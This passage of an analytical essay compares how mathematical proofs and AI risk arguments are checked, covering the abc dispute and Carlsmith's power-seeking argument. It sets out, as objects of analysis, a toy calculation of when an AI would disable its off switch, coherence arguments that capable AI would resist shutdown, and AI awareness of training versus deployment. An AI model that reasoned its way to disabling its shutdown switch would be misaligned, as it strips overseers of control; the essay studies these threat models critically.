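| There is a cheap test that any correct proof must pass | Yes. The argument must not also apply to easy problems such as k-XORSAT | Known facts about curves test the final estimates. The two sides accept no such test for Corollary 3.12 |
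| Enough independent specialists read it | Yes, from logic, complexity theory and the study of random formulas | Few got far, and many of those who vouched for the proof worked closely with Mochizuki |
| Readers can check the text in parts | Yes. Immerman could refute the logic without studying the clusters | Hardly. The disputed step relies on two earlier papers and much older work |
| The author engages with objections | For a few days. He then took down his drafts | At length with people who come to him, but he declined to lecture abroad |

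Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word* reports that some mathematicians eagerly began reading the papers in August 2012 but soon got stuck on terms for objects they had never heard of. Exact definitions can help with this, and Mochizuki gives many, but Project LANA (2026), the group trying to formalize the disputed step, found that one important word still lacks a usable definition. Mochizuki writes that the output of his algorithm is "linked" to its input by isomorphisms, which are maps that match two objects perfectly. In LANA's simplified version of the theory, any two of the objects in question are isomorphic, so calling them linked in this sense adds nothing, just as knowing that two bank accounts are both in dollars doesn't show that they hold the same amount.

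Splitting the proof into parts was also slow. LANA's members held five intensive meetings between February 2025 and February 2026, mainly to find out which statement they could not prove. The papers treat two calculations of the q-pilot's size as equivalent. One measures the size directly, and the other rebuilds a scale from information about symmetries. The "blurring" leaves some choice in how to rebuild it, and LANA needs to show that the two scales agree for at least one permitted choice. Its members believe that Corollary 3.12, and with it the abc conjecture, would then follow. They have not proved that such a choice exists, but they know of nothing that rules it out.

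Immerman identified a problem in Deolalikar's logic in one letter. Joshi's attempt to rebuild the abc proof is a useful comparison because it relies partly on tools that Scholze knows well. Woit's *A Report From Mochizuki* links to a comment in which Scholze identifies where that attempt has a problem, and to a response from Joshi. They still disagree, but about a specific point that other specialists can look up.

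A negative verdict depends less on the author's cooperation than one might expect. Readers could refute Deolalikar's proof without much help from him because they could work out what it would have to mean. Mochizuki has spent far more time explaining his proof than Deolalikar did, but his readers depend on him to understand what it means, and his answers have not been enough.

### Whether the IUT papers contain a transferable proof

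The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls what seems to be missing "transferability". In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), he wanted to explain why mathematicians accept long proofs that may well contain mistakes but reject some arguments that are almost certainly right.

One such argument is a fast test for prime numbers by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin. If a number is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers will reveal this in a quick calculation. Suppose a mathematician picks 20 smaller numbers at random and none of them reveals that her number isn't prime. A number that isn't prime would pass this test at most 1 time in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion, so she can be very confident that hers is prime. But a reader who sees the 20 numbers in print has to trust that she picked them at random, because up to a quarter of the smaller numbers may fail to reveal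 that a number isn't prime, and she could have chosen all 20 from those.

Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert who considers its steps will come to believe the conclusion without trusting the author. The proof may leave gaps, provided that experts can fill them and the steps are valid. Easwaran is mainly describing what mathematicians accept, and argues only tentatively that they are right to insist on transferability.

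Other philosophers dispute how well transferability explains the rejection of random tests. Jackson (2009) argues in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that such tests are transferable too, under any suitable definition. Don Fallis, whose earlier work Easwaran was answering, replies in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the shared goals behind transferability do not justify rejecting the tests completely. Neither objection matters much for the abc dispute, which does not involve random numbers. The important question there is whether a specialist can be convinced by reading the papers, without taking anyone's word for it.

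Scholze and Stix could not, and neither could Dupuy, who was willing to defend Mochizuki. A supporter may answer that the relevant experts are those who have mastered IUT, several of whom are convinced, but it is hard to say who has mastered it. If being convinced is the only evidence of mastery, no reader's failure can count against the proof.

LANA partly avoids this problem because one of its five core members, Yuichiro Hoshi, sat beside Mochizuki in the 2018 talks. Hoshi joined in December 2024. By LANA's account, a few members understand IUT well, even deeply, but the group as a whole does not. Over the following year and a half, LANA could question Hoshi, and later Mochizuki himself, but still could not reconstruct the step. A transferable proof should have convinced a team like this from the text alone. Many of LANA's members think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could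 formalize, though the group did not fully agree on that. On this evidence, the papers do not meet Easwaran's standard at Corollary 3.12. The corollary could still be true, and Mochizuki could have a good argument for it that he has not managed to write down.

This also limits what other specialists can learn from the journal's acceptance. The referees' approval is testimony, and experts aren't supposed to need testimony to accept a transferable proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closer to this standard, although nobody has read it. Easwaran regards computer proofs as borderline but transferable in principle, because readers can run the program themselves.

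Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concluded from LANA's findings that refereeing had failed and that the journal had published a proof with a gap where Scholze and Stix said it was. A commenter, Wolfgang Keller, objected that LANA does not simply repeat their criticism. LANA agrees that Scholze and Stix's loop of comparisons is inconsistent and that correcting it would make the inequality useless. But it reads Mochizuki as comparing two quantities on the same side of the theta-link (the gluing between the two copies of the data), in which case his argument never goes around the loop. Woit replied that Scholze and Stix never claimed to prove that the gap could not be filled, and that Mochizuki has yet to produce a convincing alternative.

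Both have a point. LANA's analysis supports the charge that a step is missing. It gives less support to the stronger view that the whole strategy is hopeless, which Stix expressed in 2018 when he called the gap "unfixable".

### Who owes the explanation

Many mathematicians think it is the author's job to convince others that a proof is correct. A year after Deolalikar's claim, Lipton wrote that the first onus is on the author, and he added in a comment that authors should state their new ideas at the start, as clearly and quickly as possible. O'Neil went further, imagining that Mochizuki disappeared into a forest and that somebody, M, read everything he had written and rewrote it in normal language. She would call the result the "Mochizuki and M Theorem" and give the two equal credit.

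Lipton had seen an earlier dispute over an unclear proof. Ernst Mayr claimed to show that a computer can always decide whether a system of counters can reach a given state. Many people did not believe the proof because it was unclear in many places. Rao Kosaraju thought it was wrong and wrote another. Some people then said that Kosaraju's proof was essentially Mayr's, written clearly, and the argument over credit became messy. If an author leaves the explaining to others, it may be impossible to say afterward who proved the theorem.

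Mochizuki's supporters warned early readers against carrying over intuitions from existing theory, and Mochizuki complains that Scholze and Stix criticized their own simplification of his theory. *ABC is Still a Conjecture* reproduces a passage in which he writes that the only justification he and his colleagues could find for treating the copies as identical was "I don't see why not". His complaint is reasonable, because a critic who wants to refute a theory by refuting a simplified version has to show that the simplification loses nothing important.

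But the critics, too, think the other side has skipped a step that it needs to explain. Woit says nobody has given any argument for the equality that LANA is missing, except that it is obvious.

 

A critic who says only that Corollary 3.12 is unproved needs to point to the missing step, and Mochizuki then has to supply it. If the critic says that Mochizuki's strategy cannot work, the critic has to show that the simplification is harmless. Scholze has made both claims, but only his claim that the corollary is unproved has held up well.

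Requiring critics to master a theory first is not unfair in itself, since every specialty requires years of study. Rittberg, Tanswell and Van Bendegem (2018), in *Epistemic Injustice in Mathematics*, distinguish such ordinary obstacles from unjust ones. They argue that some "folk theorems", results that insiders treat as known although there may be no proper published proof, can unjustly exclude outsiders. An outsider who works hard can get through a long paper but cannot study an argument that nobody has written down. The requirement also needs a limit, because an author who alone decides when a critic has understood enough can dismiss any criticism.

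### Whether the disagreement is deep

Philosophers call a disagreement deep if it resists rational resolution because the parties start from different principles. Robert Fogelin, who introduced the term, distinguished this from mere stubbornness, which an impartial spectator could detect. In *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, Aberdein argues that deep disagreements also occur in mathematics and offers the abc dispute as a possible example.

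Aberdein considers four criteria for deep disagreement from the philosopher Michael Lynch. The parties must share a goal, but their principles must recommend different methods that can lead to incompatible beliefs. No further principle acceptable to both sides would settle the matter, and neither side can defend its own principle without arguing in a circle. Aberdein's own, simpler definition is that two people disagree deeply if they hold theories whose key components cannot be matched up without changing their meaning.

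The abc dispute looks deep by Aberdein's definition. Mochizuki's separately labeled copies are essential to his theory and have no counterpart in the version that Scholze and Stix examined. In a reply quoted in *easy as abc*, he wrote after the talks that they had been "ultimately unable to communicate" about whether this difference mattered.

Lynch's criteria lead to a different answer, because both sides seem to accept that a complete Lean proof would settle the question. LANA has also expressed the open question as a single equation between two maps and discusses it with Mochizuki, which would be hard to explain if the two sides had no common language. The dispute therefore looks more like one over an ordinary unproved step that took years to locate.

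### Perelman, Blum and Babai

Conditions drawn from two cases will naturally fit those two cases, so it helps to try them on others.

The Poincaré conjecture says that a finite three-dimensional space without edges is essentially a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman posted three preprints proving it, and more, between November 2002 and July 2003, and never sent them to a journal. O'Neil points out that Perelman had written little more than an outline, but that he followed Richard Hamilton's well-known method and answered experts' questions. Hamilton's method changes a space's shape so that its curvature evens out, much as heat spreads through metal. Specialists already knew the main obstacle, that the space may pinch apart along the way, so they could see what Perelman had added and check it piece by piece.

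O'Neil writes that this took a few months. Experts became hopeful early, but the teams filling in the details did not finish their long accounts until 2006. This is the best example of readers publicly establishing that an unrefereed proof is correct, and it took several groups of specialists about three years.

Perelman's case also rules out isolation as an explanation of the abc dispute. *sums and products*, a LessWrong post, observes that Wiles, Perelman and Mochizuki all worked in isolation. Mochizuki differs from the other two in that he built a whole theory with aims well beyond the conjecture.

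Norbert Blum, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, posted a claimed proof that P ≠ NP on August 11, 2017. He worked with circuits, which compute by combining "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians can prove that some problems need enormous circuits if "not" is forbidden, and Blum claimed that a standard way of proving this also works when "not" is allowed. But in the 1980s Éva Tardos had described a function that needs enormous circuits without "not" and only modest ones with it. Readers soon pointed out that Blum's argument would also show, falsely, that her function needs enormous circuits even with "not". He withdrew the paper on August 30 and said the proof was wrong.

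All five conditions held, and the verdict took less than three weeks. The test was the same kind as the k-XORSAT test in 2010. The main difference from Deolalikar's case is that Blum agreed with his critics, so nobody was left wondering years later whether a journal was reviewing a repaired version.

In November 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. He claimed that it was far faster than any known before, though not quite polynomial. A leading conference accepted a short version in 2016. Harald Helfgott, who was studying the proof to present it at a seminar in Paris, then found an error in the analysis of the running time. On January 4, 2017, Babai announced that the algorithm was slower than he had claimed. Five days later he announced a repair that essentially restored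 his original claim, and Helfgott confirmed it.

Babai's proof met the conditions about as well as any proof could, yet nobody found the error for about fourteen months, despite intense interest from specialists. Helfgott found it when he had to explain the whole argument to other people, much as Katz found the gap in Wiles's proof when he had to check every step. The conditions make it likely that readers will settle an objection quickly once somebody raises it, but they do not guarantee that anybody will raise it soon.

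### What it means when nobody objects

These claims all concerned famous problems, and most of their authors were already respected. According to Scientific American's *Contrasts in Number Theory*, when somebody announces a proof of a big conjecture, many mathematicians in the area usually start reading it. Most papers get far less attention. One commenter under Lipton's anniversary post thought that a new claim about P and NP appears every month or so, and that many are better presented than Deolalikar's. Nobody has counted how many of these claims a specialist reads. Anyone who judges open scrutiny by its famous successes will therefore overestimate how often it happens.

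AI has made the shortage of readers more obvious. Five weeks after OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, Xena reported that nobody had systematically run the basic tests on the Lean code that came with many of them. AI can help with the reading, as it did with Masullo's draft, but somebody still has to decide whether the problems it reports are real.

Finding an error is a very different kind of evidence from failing to find one, because once a reader has located an error, others can check it without repeating the search. Anyone who knows the field can confirm that Blum's argument applies to Tardos's function, no matter who noticed or how many people had missed it. But an objection must concern something the author actually claimed, which is why Scholze and Stix's objection has been so much harder to settle.

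If no one has found an error in an argument, how reassuring that is depends largely on who looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that a competent person who studies it has an 80% chance of finding and reporting the flaw if there is one. If it is 90% likely that such a person has studied the argument, the absence of objections lowers the chance of a flaw to about 22%. If it is only 5% likely, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 49%. An outsider who sees a page without objections usually cannot tell which case applies.

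Offering a reward does not necessarily help. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami, who also supports LANA, announced a million-dollar prize for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential defect in IUT. If nobody ever wins it, that would be weak evidence for the theory, though supporters may be tempted to count it in the theory's favor. Woit writes that the experts he used to consult told him long ago that the subject was a waste of time and that they would no longer engage with it. A defect is also much harder to demonstrate in a paper when the complaint is that an argument is missing.

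## Whether an argument about AI risk can be checked like a proof

Someone who wants forum scrutiny to count for as much as refereeing can build the following argument from the mathematical cases:

1. Open scrutiny found fatal errors in Deolalikar's proof within about a week.
2. A journal accepted Mochizuki's proof, and its acceptance did not settle the dispute.
3. So acceptance by a journal is neither necessary nor sufficient for an argument to be reliable.
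4. Conceptual AI risk arguments resemble mathematical proofs in the respects that made open scrutiny work.
5. So forum scrutiny can replace refereeing for conceptual AI risk arguments.

All three statements are true, but statement 3 doesn't quite follow from statements 1 and 2. Deolalikar's readers showed that people can discover that a proof is wrong without a referee, but the claim that acceptance is unnecessary is about arguments that are right. Perelman's proof supports that claim, because specialists accept it even though he never sent it to a journal. For anyone who still expects Mochizuki to fill his gap, da Costa and Doria's flawed paper, which a journal also published, shows that acceptance is not sufficient.

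Statement 3 also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. A positive result on a medical test is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the disease, but doctors still use the test because the result changes how likely the disease is. To replace refereeing, forum scrutiny would have to separate good arguments from bad ones about as well as referees do, whether or not the arguments are famous. The 2010 case is evidence for that only if AI risk arguments also meet the conditions that let readers reach a verdict on Deolalikar's proof. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on statement 4.

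### Carlsmith's six premises

A fair test of statement 4 needs a carefully laid out argument about AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides one into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, hoped the numbers would make it easier for people to disagree productively.

The argument concerns AI systems with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model represents fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

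| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Estimate in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
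| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance of disempowerment if misbehaving systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, so the table gives his 2021 estimates.

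Premise 3 needs the most explanation. A company may prefer a system that does not seek power, but somebody may still deploy one that does if it is much easier to build and looks fine in tests. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that only systems with particular incentives would pretend to be safe.

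Most forum posts are much less explicit than Carlsmith's argument. If readers cannot check his argument as they would check a proof, they will probably do no better with the posts.

### What a critic can attack

A critic can attack one of Carlsmith's definitions, inferences, or estimates, or the way he divided the argument into steps. An objection to a definition or inference can settle the point in dispute, but closer reading usually can't settle a disagreement about an estimate or about how the argument was divided.

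Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a footnote he considers defining it instead as any drastic fall in the expected value of the future. On that definition, learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought could be an existential catastrophe, even though nothing had happened to anyone. This example is enough to show that the definition needs repair, and any reader can check it, as any reader could check Williams's construction in 2010.

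Other terms are harder to define precisely. Premise 3 does not specify how much harder "much harder" is. Carlsmith admits that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market, and that two people who disagree about one of them may be interpreting it differently. But more precise wording can exclude scenarios that people were right to worry about. Tao identified two possible meanings of Deolalikar's undefined notion and showed that the proof needed both. A critic who tries this with "much harder" will find a range of meanings, and the argument still works under many of them, though with a somewhat different probability.

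Multiplying the estimates is valid as long as each one assumes the earlier premises are true. This is easy to get wrong. If two premises each have a 50% chance of being true, but are always true or false together, the chance that both are true is 50%, not 25%. A critic who caught an author multiplying these probabilities as if the premises were independent would have found a mistake that the author could not reasonably deny.

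Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial" and lists what could stop an AI system, including people who notice what it is doing, better defenses against hacking, and the billions of dollars it costs to build a chip factory. In a mathematical proof, a step like this would be a gap, and the proof would fail until somebody filled it. Carlsmith instead made it a premise and gave it a probability of 40%. An objection to the step therefore lowers the final probability but does not refute the argument, and even a 5% chance of catastrophe may be a good reason to act.

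Disagreements about the estimates are the most likely to last. A critic who raises premise 3 from 40% to 80% and leaves the rest alone doubles the total to about 10%, while one who lowers it to 10% gets a total of about 1.3%. Neither has made an error that the other can point to. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The experts later commissioned to review his report had to choose estimates too.

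New evidence can change an estimate even when rereading the text can't. Carlsmith based his 65% for premise 1 on forecasts that his report does not discuss. AI has become far more capable since, so someone estimating premise 1 now would probably start much higher. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted, but if premise 5 is true, the confirmation will come too late to be useful.

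How the argument is divided into premises also affects the answer. Many people hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so longer arguments tend to get lower totals. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Using fewer premises can make the total too high, because a single broad premise may contain several claims that all have to be true. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, since he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

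*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) regroups Carlsmith's premises into similar but not identical claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Strategic awareness, in Carlsmith's version, is about understanding the effects of power. A system could have one kind of knowledge without the other, so refuting a claim in one version may not affect the other version.

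Refuting a premise does not refute the conclusion either. For instance, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives to build them were weak. The argument does resemble a proof in this respect, because P ≠ NP may be true even though Deolalikar did not prove it. But Deolalikar's failed proof gives no support to P ≠ NP, while Carlsmith wrote that if one of his premises turned out to be false he would feel much less worried, not that he would stop worrying.

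### Arguments that prove too much

In 2010 Moore pointed out that the reasoning in Deolalikar's proof would also show that k-XORSAT, an easy problem, is hard, so he did not need to find the faulty step. Philosophers say that an argument with this defect proves too much, and people have looked for the same defect in arguments about AI.

One common argument is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. This refutes the general rule that a more intelligent species controls a less intelligent one. But a defender can propose a narrower rule, that control requires enough intelligence to accumulate culture and technology, which advanced AI would have.

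Deolalikar argued similarly in reply to Moore, and a commenter showed that the argument was circular. Nobody has a comparable way to show whether advanced AI would be to people as people are to chimpanzees, or as chimpanzees are to mice. Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee argument suggestive but "far from airtight", and his six premises do not depend on it.

The comparison with corporations is closer to the six premises. Corporations make plans, pursue goals and outperform individuals at many tasks, but they have not permanently disempowered humanity. If the reasoning about APS systems applied equally well to corporations, it would lead to a false conclusion. Carlsmith replies in a footnote that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them, which would not be true of a corporation without any people in it. He also concedes that his background picture may mislead readers by neglecting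 the difference between individuals and groups.

That reply is plausible but does not settle the matter. Moore's test was decisive because mathematicians had proved both that k-XORSAT has the clusters and that a fast algorithm solves it. The corporate comparison is not decisive, because someone could dispute that a corporation is more intelligent than its employees in the sense that matters, or that people fully control the largest corporations. It is still useful, because the author has to name a difference and defend it.

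The same test can refute a narrow claim, including a skeptic's. Some people object that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can meaningfully call one thing more intelligent than another. Carlsmith answers that houses also differ in many ways, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. He also cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which turns familiar arguments that machines cannot be more intelligent than humans into arguments that they cannot be larger. Machines can be larger than humans, so an objection that carries over unchanged cannot be sound.

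### How far specialists agree

Much of a conceptual argument depends on judgment, so statement 4 is more plausible if specialists who read the same text tend to judge it alike. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, are fairly optimistic about this. They think people find it easier to agree on the quality of an argument than on the conclusion, especially when they can see which points others have already raised. They call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by debating arguments. They give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a question that is not conceptual.

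Their dataset contains 951 rated critiques of short texts about AI safety, ethics, politics and other subjects. One text argues for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because voters can then be honest without thinking about strategy. A critique of this text describes a voter, Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C has no chance and B might beat A, Alice should vote only for A. Four raters scored the critique's correctness at 0.96 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but its overall value at only 0.27 to 0.35. They agreed that the objection was right but did limited damage to the case for approval voting.

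This is one example that the researchers chose to print. The raters were a small group who could revise their scores after discussing their larger disagreements, and one of them, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. Still, the example shows that a correct objection can leave most of a conceptual argument intact, which rarely happens when somebody finds a false step in a proof.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) report a less encouraging result in *TASTE*. They asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 proposals that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had written for experimental safety research. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Choosing at random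 would produce a match about 50% of the time.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% with the other pair of researchers afterward. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept cases where a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 77% therefore applies to cases selected for being clear. On an ordinary pair of proposals, the researchers agreed hardly more often than chance.

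More careful reading would probably have removed only some of the disagreement in the recorded discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AIs would behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Two people who assign different probabilities to Carlsmith's premise 3 may well differ in their factual expectations too.

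*TASTE* is indirect evidence about risk arguments, because choosing the better of two proposals is a different task from finding an error. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, according to a calculation by a commenter on the LessWrong version, who doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Specialists with a week, like those who read Deolalikar's paper, might agree more often.

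TASTE so far gives little support to the hope that AI will do for these arguments what Lean does for proofs. Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the others scored near chance. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reran the test in November and found that two other new models scored near chance. With so few pairs, differences of several points between models mean little, but no model has come close to the researchers' 77%.

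*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have progressed rapidly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It says that many of the tasks people want AI to help with in managing AI risk lack practical feedback of this kind.

### The parts that mathematics can check

A defender of statement 4 can correctly reply that some parts of an AI risk argument are formal, and that readers can check those parts exactly as they would check mathematics. Multiplying probabilities is one such part. The claim that an AI system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off is another, because it can be written as a small calculation.

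Suppose that reaching its goal is worth V to the system, that people will switch it off before it finishes with probability p, and that disabling the switch costs it c. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it disables the switch, it gets V − c. Disabling the switch is better whenever

pV > c.

With V = 100, p = 0.1 and c = 5, the system's expected value is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 95 if it disables the switch. A program could verify the algebra, and a forum reader who found an error in it would end the dispute about that step. But the calculation applies only if the system chooses by comparing expected values, and algebra can't show that a trained AI system does this. Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on such models, so his argument covers more kinds of AI but contains less mathematics for a reader to check.

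Cooper and colleagues make the same distinction in the study of voting. They treat it as a mathematical question whether a set of voting rules is contradictory, and as a conceptual question whether a formal definition of fairness captures what people mean by the word. Lean's users face the same conceptual difficulty when they check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant, but in mathematics the proof is usually most of the work. In an argument about AI risk, the proof may take three lines, and nearly all the disagreement is about whether it describes real systems.

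An argument can also pass every formal check and still contain an error that readers agree on. One text in the dataset claims to derive what somebody ought to do from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so a proof checker would accept the argument. One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters scored the strength of this objection at 0 or 0.1 out of 1, since premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The model Claude Opus 4 mistakenly scored it 0.9. Another critique finds the hidden "ought" in premise 2, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. All three raters scored that objection 1.

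Careful readers on a forum could probably find this error within minutes, and they could find similar errors in an argument about AI risk, because they only have to work out what the premises mean. But to show that Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is wrong, they would have to know how governments, companies and AI systems would behave after a disaster that has never happened.

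## What forum scrutiny of AI risk arguments has found

Forum readers should be better at finding errors of logic in an AI risk argument than at settling its estimates. Three disputes on LessWrong and the closely related Effective Altruism Forum give some idea of how far this holds. They concern theorems in decision theory, a way of counting the goals an AI might have, and a forecasting model of about 300 lines of code. All three were prominent, so they probably show forum scrutiny working better than it usually does.

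### What the coherence theorems prove

The calculation about the off switch applies only to a system that compares expected values. For years, writers on AI safety thought they had a general reason to expect capable systems to do this. An agent maximizes expected utility if somebody can give each outcome a number such that the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The writers cited "coherence theorems" to claim that any agent that does not fit this description is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such strategies, so it would maximize expected utility. It would then probably gather resources and resist shutdown.

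The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the cited theorems and reported in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them proves that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, establishes that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it isn't about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes two of the four axioms.

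One of those two is completeness. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent can have a Fabergé egg or its wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If it still prefers neither, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. No set of utilities can represent these preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, but the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

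Philosophers have tried to show that such an agent will lose out, using an argument called a money pump. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. Somebody offers it the album in exchange for both, and then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both and end up a dollar poorer, but it doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent keeps the album, because it likes the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar it gave up.

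Thornley proves that following this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason ahead, and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). Such an agent avoids dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for completeness and the other three axioms, but his arguments for those three assume completeness.

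Thornley traced the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, so it had circulated for about sixteen years, although a reader only had to look up the theorems to see the problem. Parts of the objection had appeared earlier. Around 2019, John Wentworth described on LessWrong an agent that will not trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or the reverse. He noted that this agent is not necessarily exploitable, even though no utility function describes it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had argued that coherence does not imply worrying goal-directed behavior, and Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had argued against Shah. But Thornley knew of nobody who had pointed out that the theorems did not exist.

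A critic in the comments answered with a small theorem, which says that an agent nobody can exploit does not have a certain kind of circular preference. An agent with such preferences would pay to move from a first situation to a second and from the second to a third, and would then move back to the first for free. Somebody could take it through this cycle and keep the money. Thornley replied that ruling out circular preferences is much weaker than proving that an agent maximizes expected utility.

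The critic accepted that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, but thought the definition odd, because any plain-English statement of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions. The critic also said that people had already questioned whether an AI must have preferences of the required kind. By the end, the critic wrote that the two seemed to "agree on the object-level facts" and differed only about whether other writers had made a major error.

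### Whether an agent would fill the gaps in its preferences

Meanwhile, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell retracted the earlier claim about pizza and argued that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John would veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they therefore have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

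They can do better by signing a contract. John gives up his veto with some probability, which lets some mushroom pizzas become anchovy. David does the same, which lets some anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. If they choose the two probabilities so that they eat anchovy as often as before, the only overall effect is more pepperoni and less mushroom, which suits both. Wentworth and Lorell inferred that any system with gaps of this kind has a reason to fill them, and will then behave like a utility maximizer. They presented the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and listed its weak points, one of which is that John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

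*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written for a research program in the summer of 2023, contains theorems that support the opposing view. They show that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences and still avoid sure losses, even when it is uncertain what will happen, if it compares whole plans and follows a rule much like Thornley's. A further worry is that following the rule through many choices might gradually make the agent behave as if it had no gaps. According to the post, this does not happen when the agent knows which choices may arise. If options appear that it had never considered, it may fill some gaps, but never all of them. Wentworth commented on drafts of the post and returned to the subject in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which covers a simplified setting where the result of every action is certain.

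The mathematics can establish what an agent with a given rule would do, but not which rule training will produce. Which rule it produces matters in practice because Thornley has proposed building AI systems with incomplete preferences so that they do not resist shutdown. The proposal may fail if such systems would tend to fill the gaps in their preferences. If they can keep those gaps, capable AI need not maximize expected utility, and one common argument that it will seek power fails. Other arguments remain. Thornley's critic, for example, thought there were plausible reasons, independent of coherence, to expect goal-directed AI.

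### How to count the ways an AI could scheme

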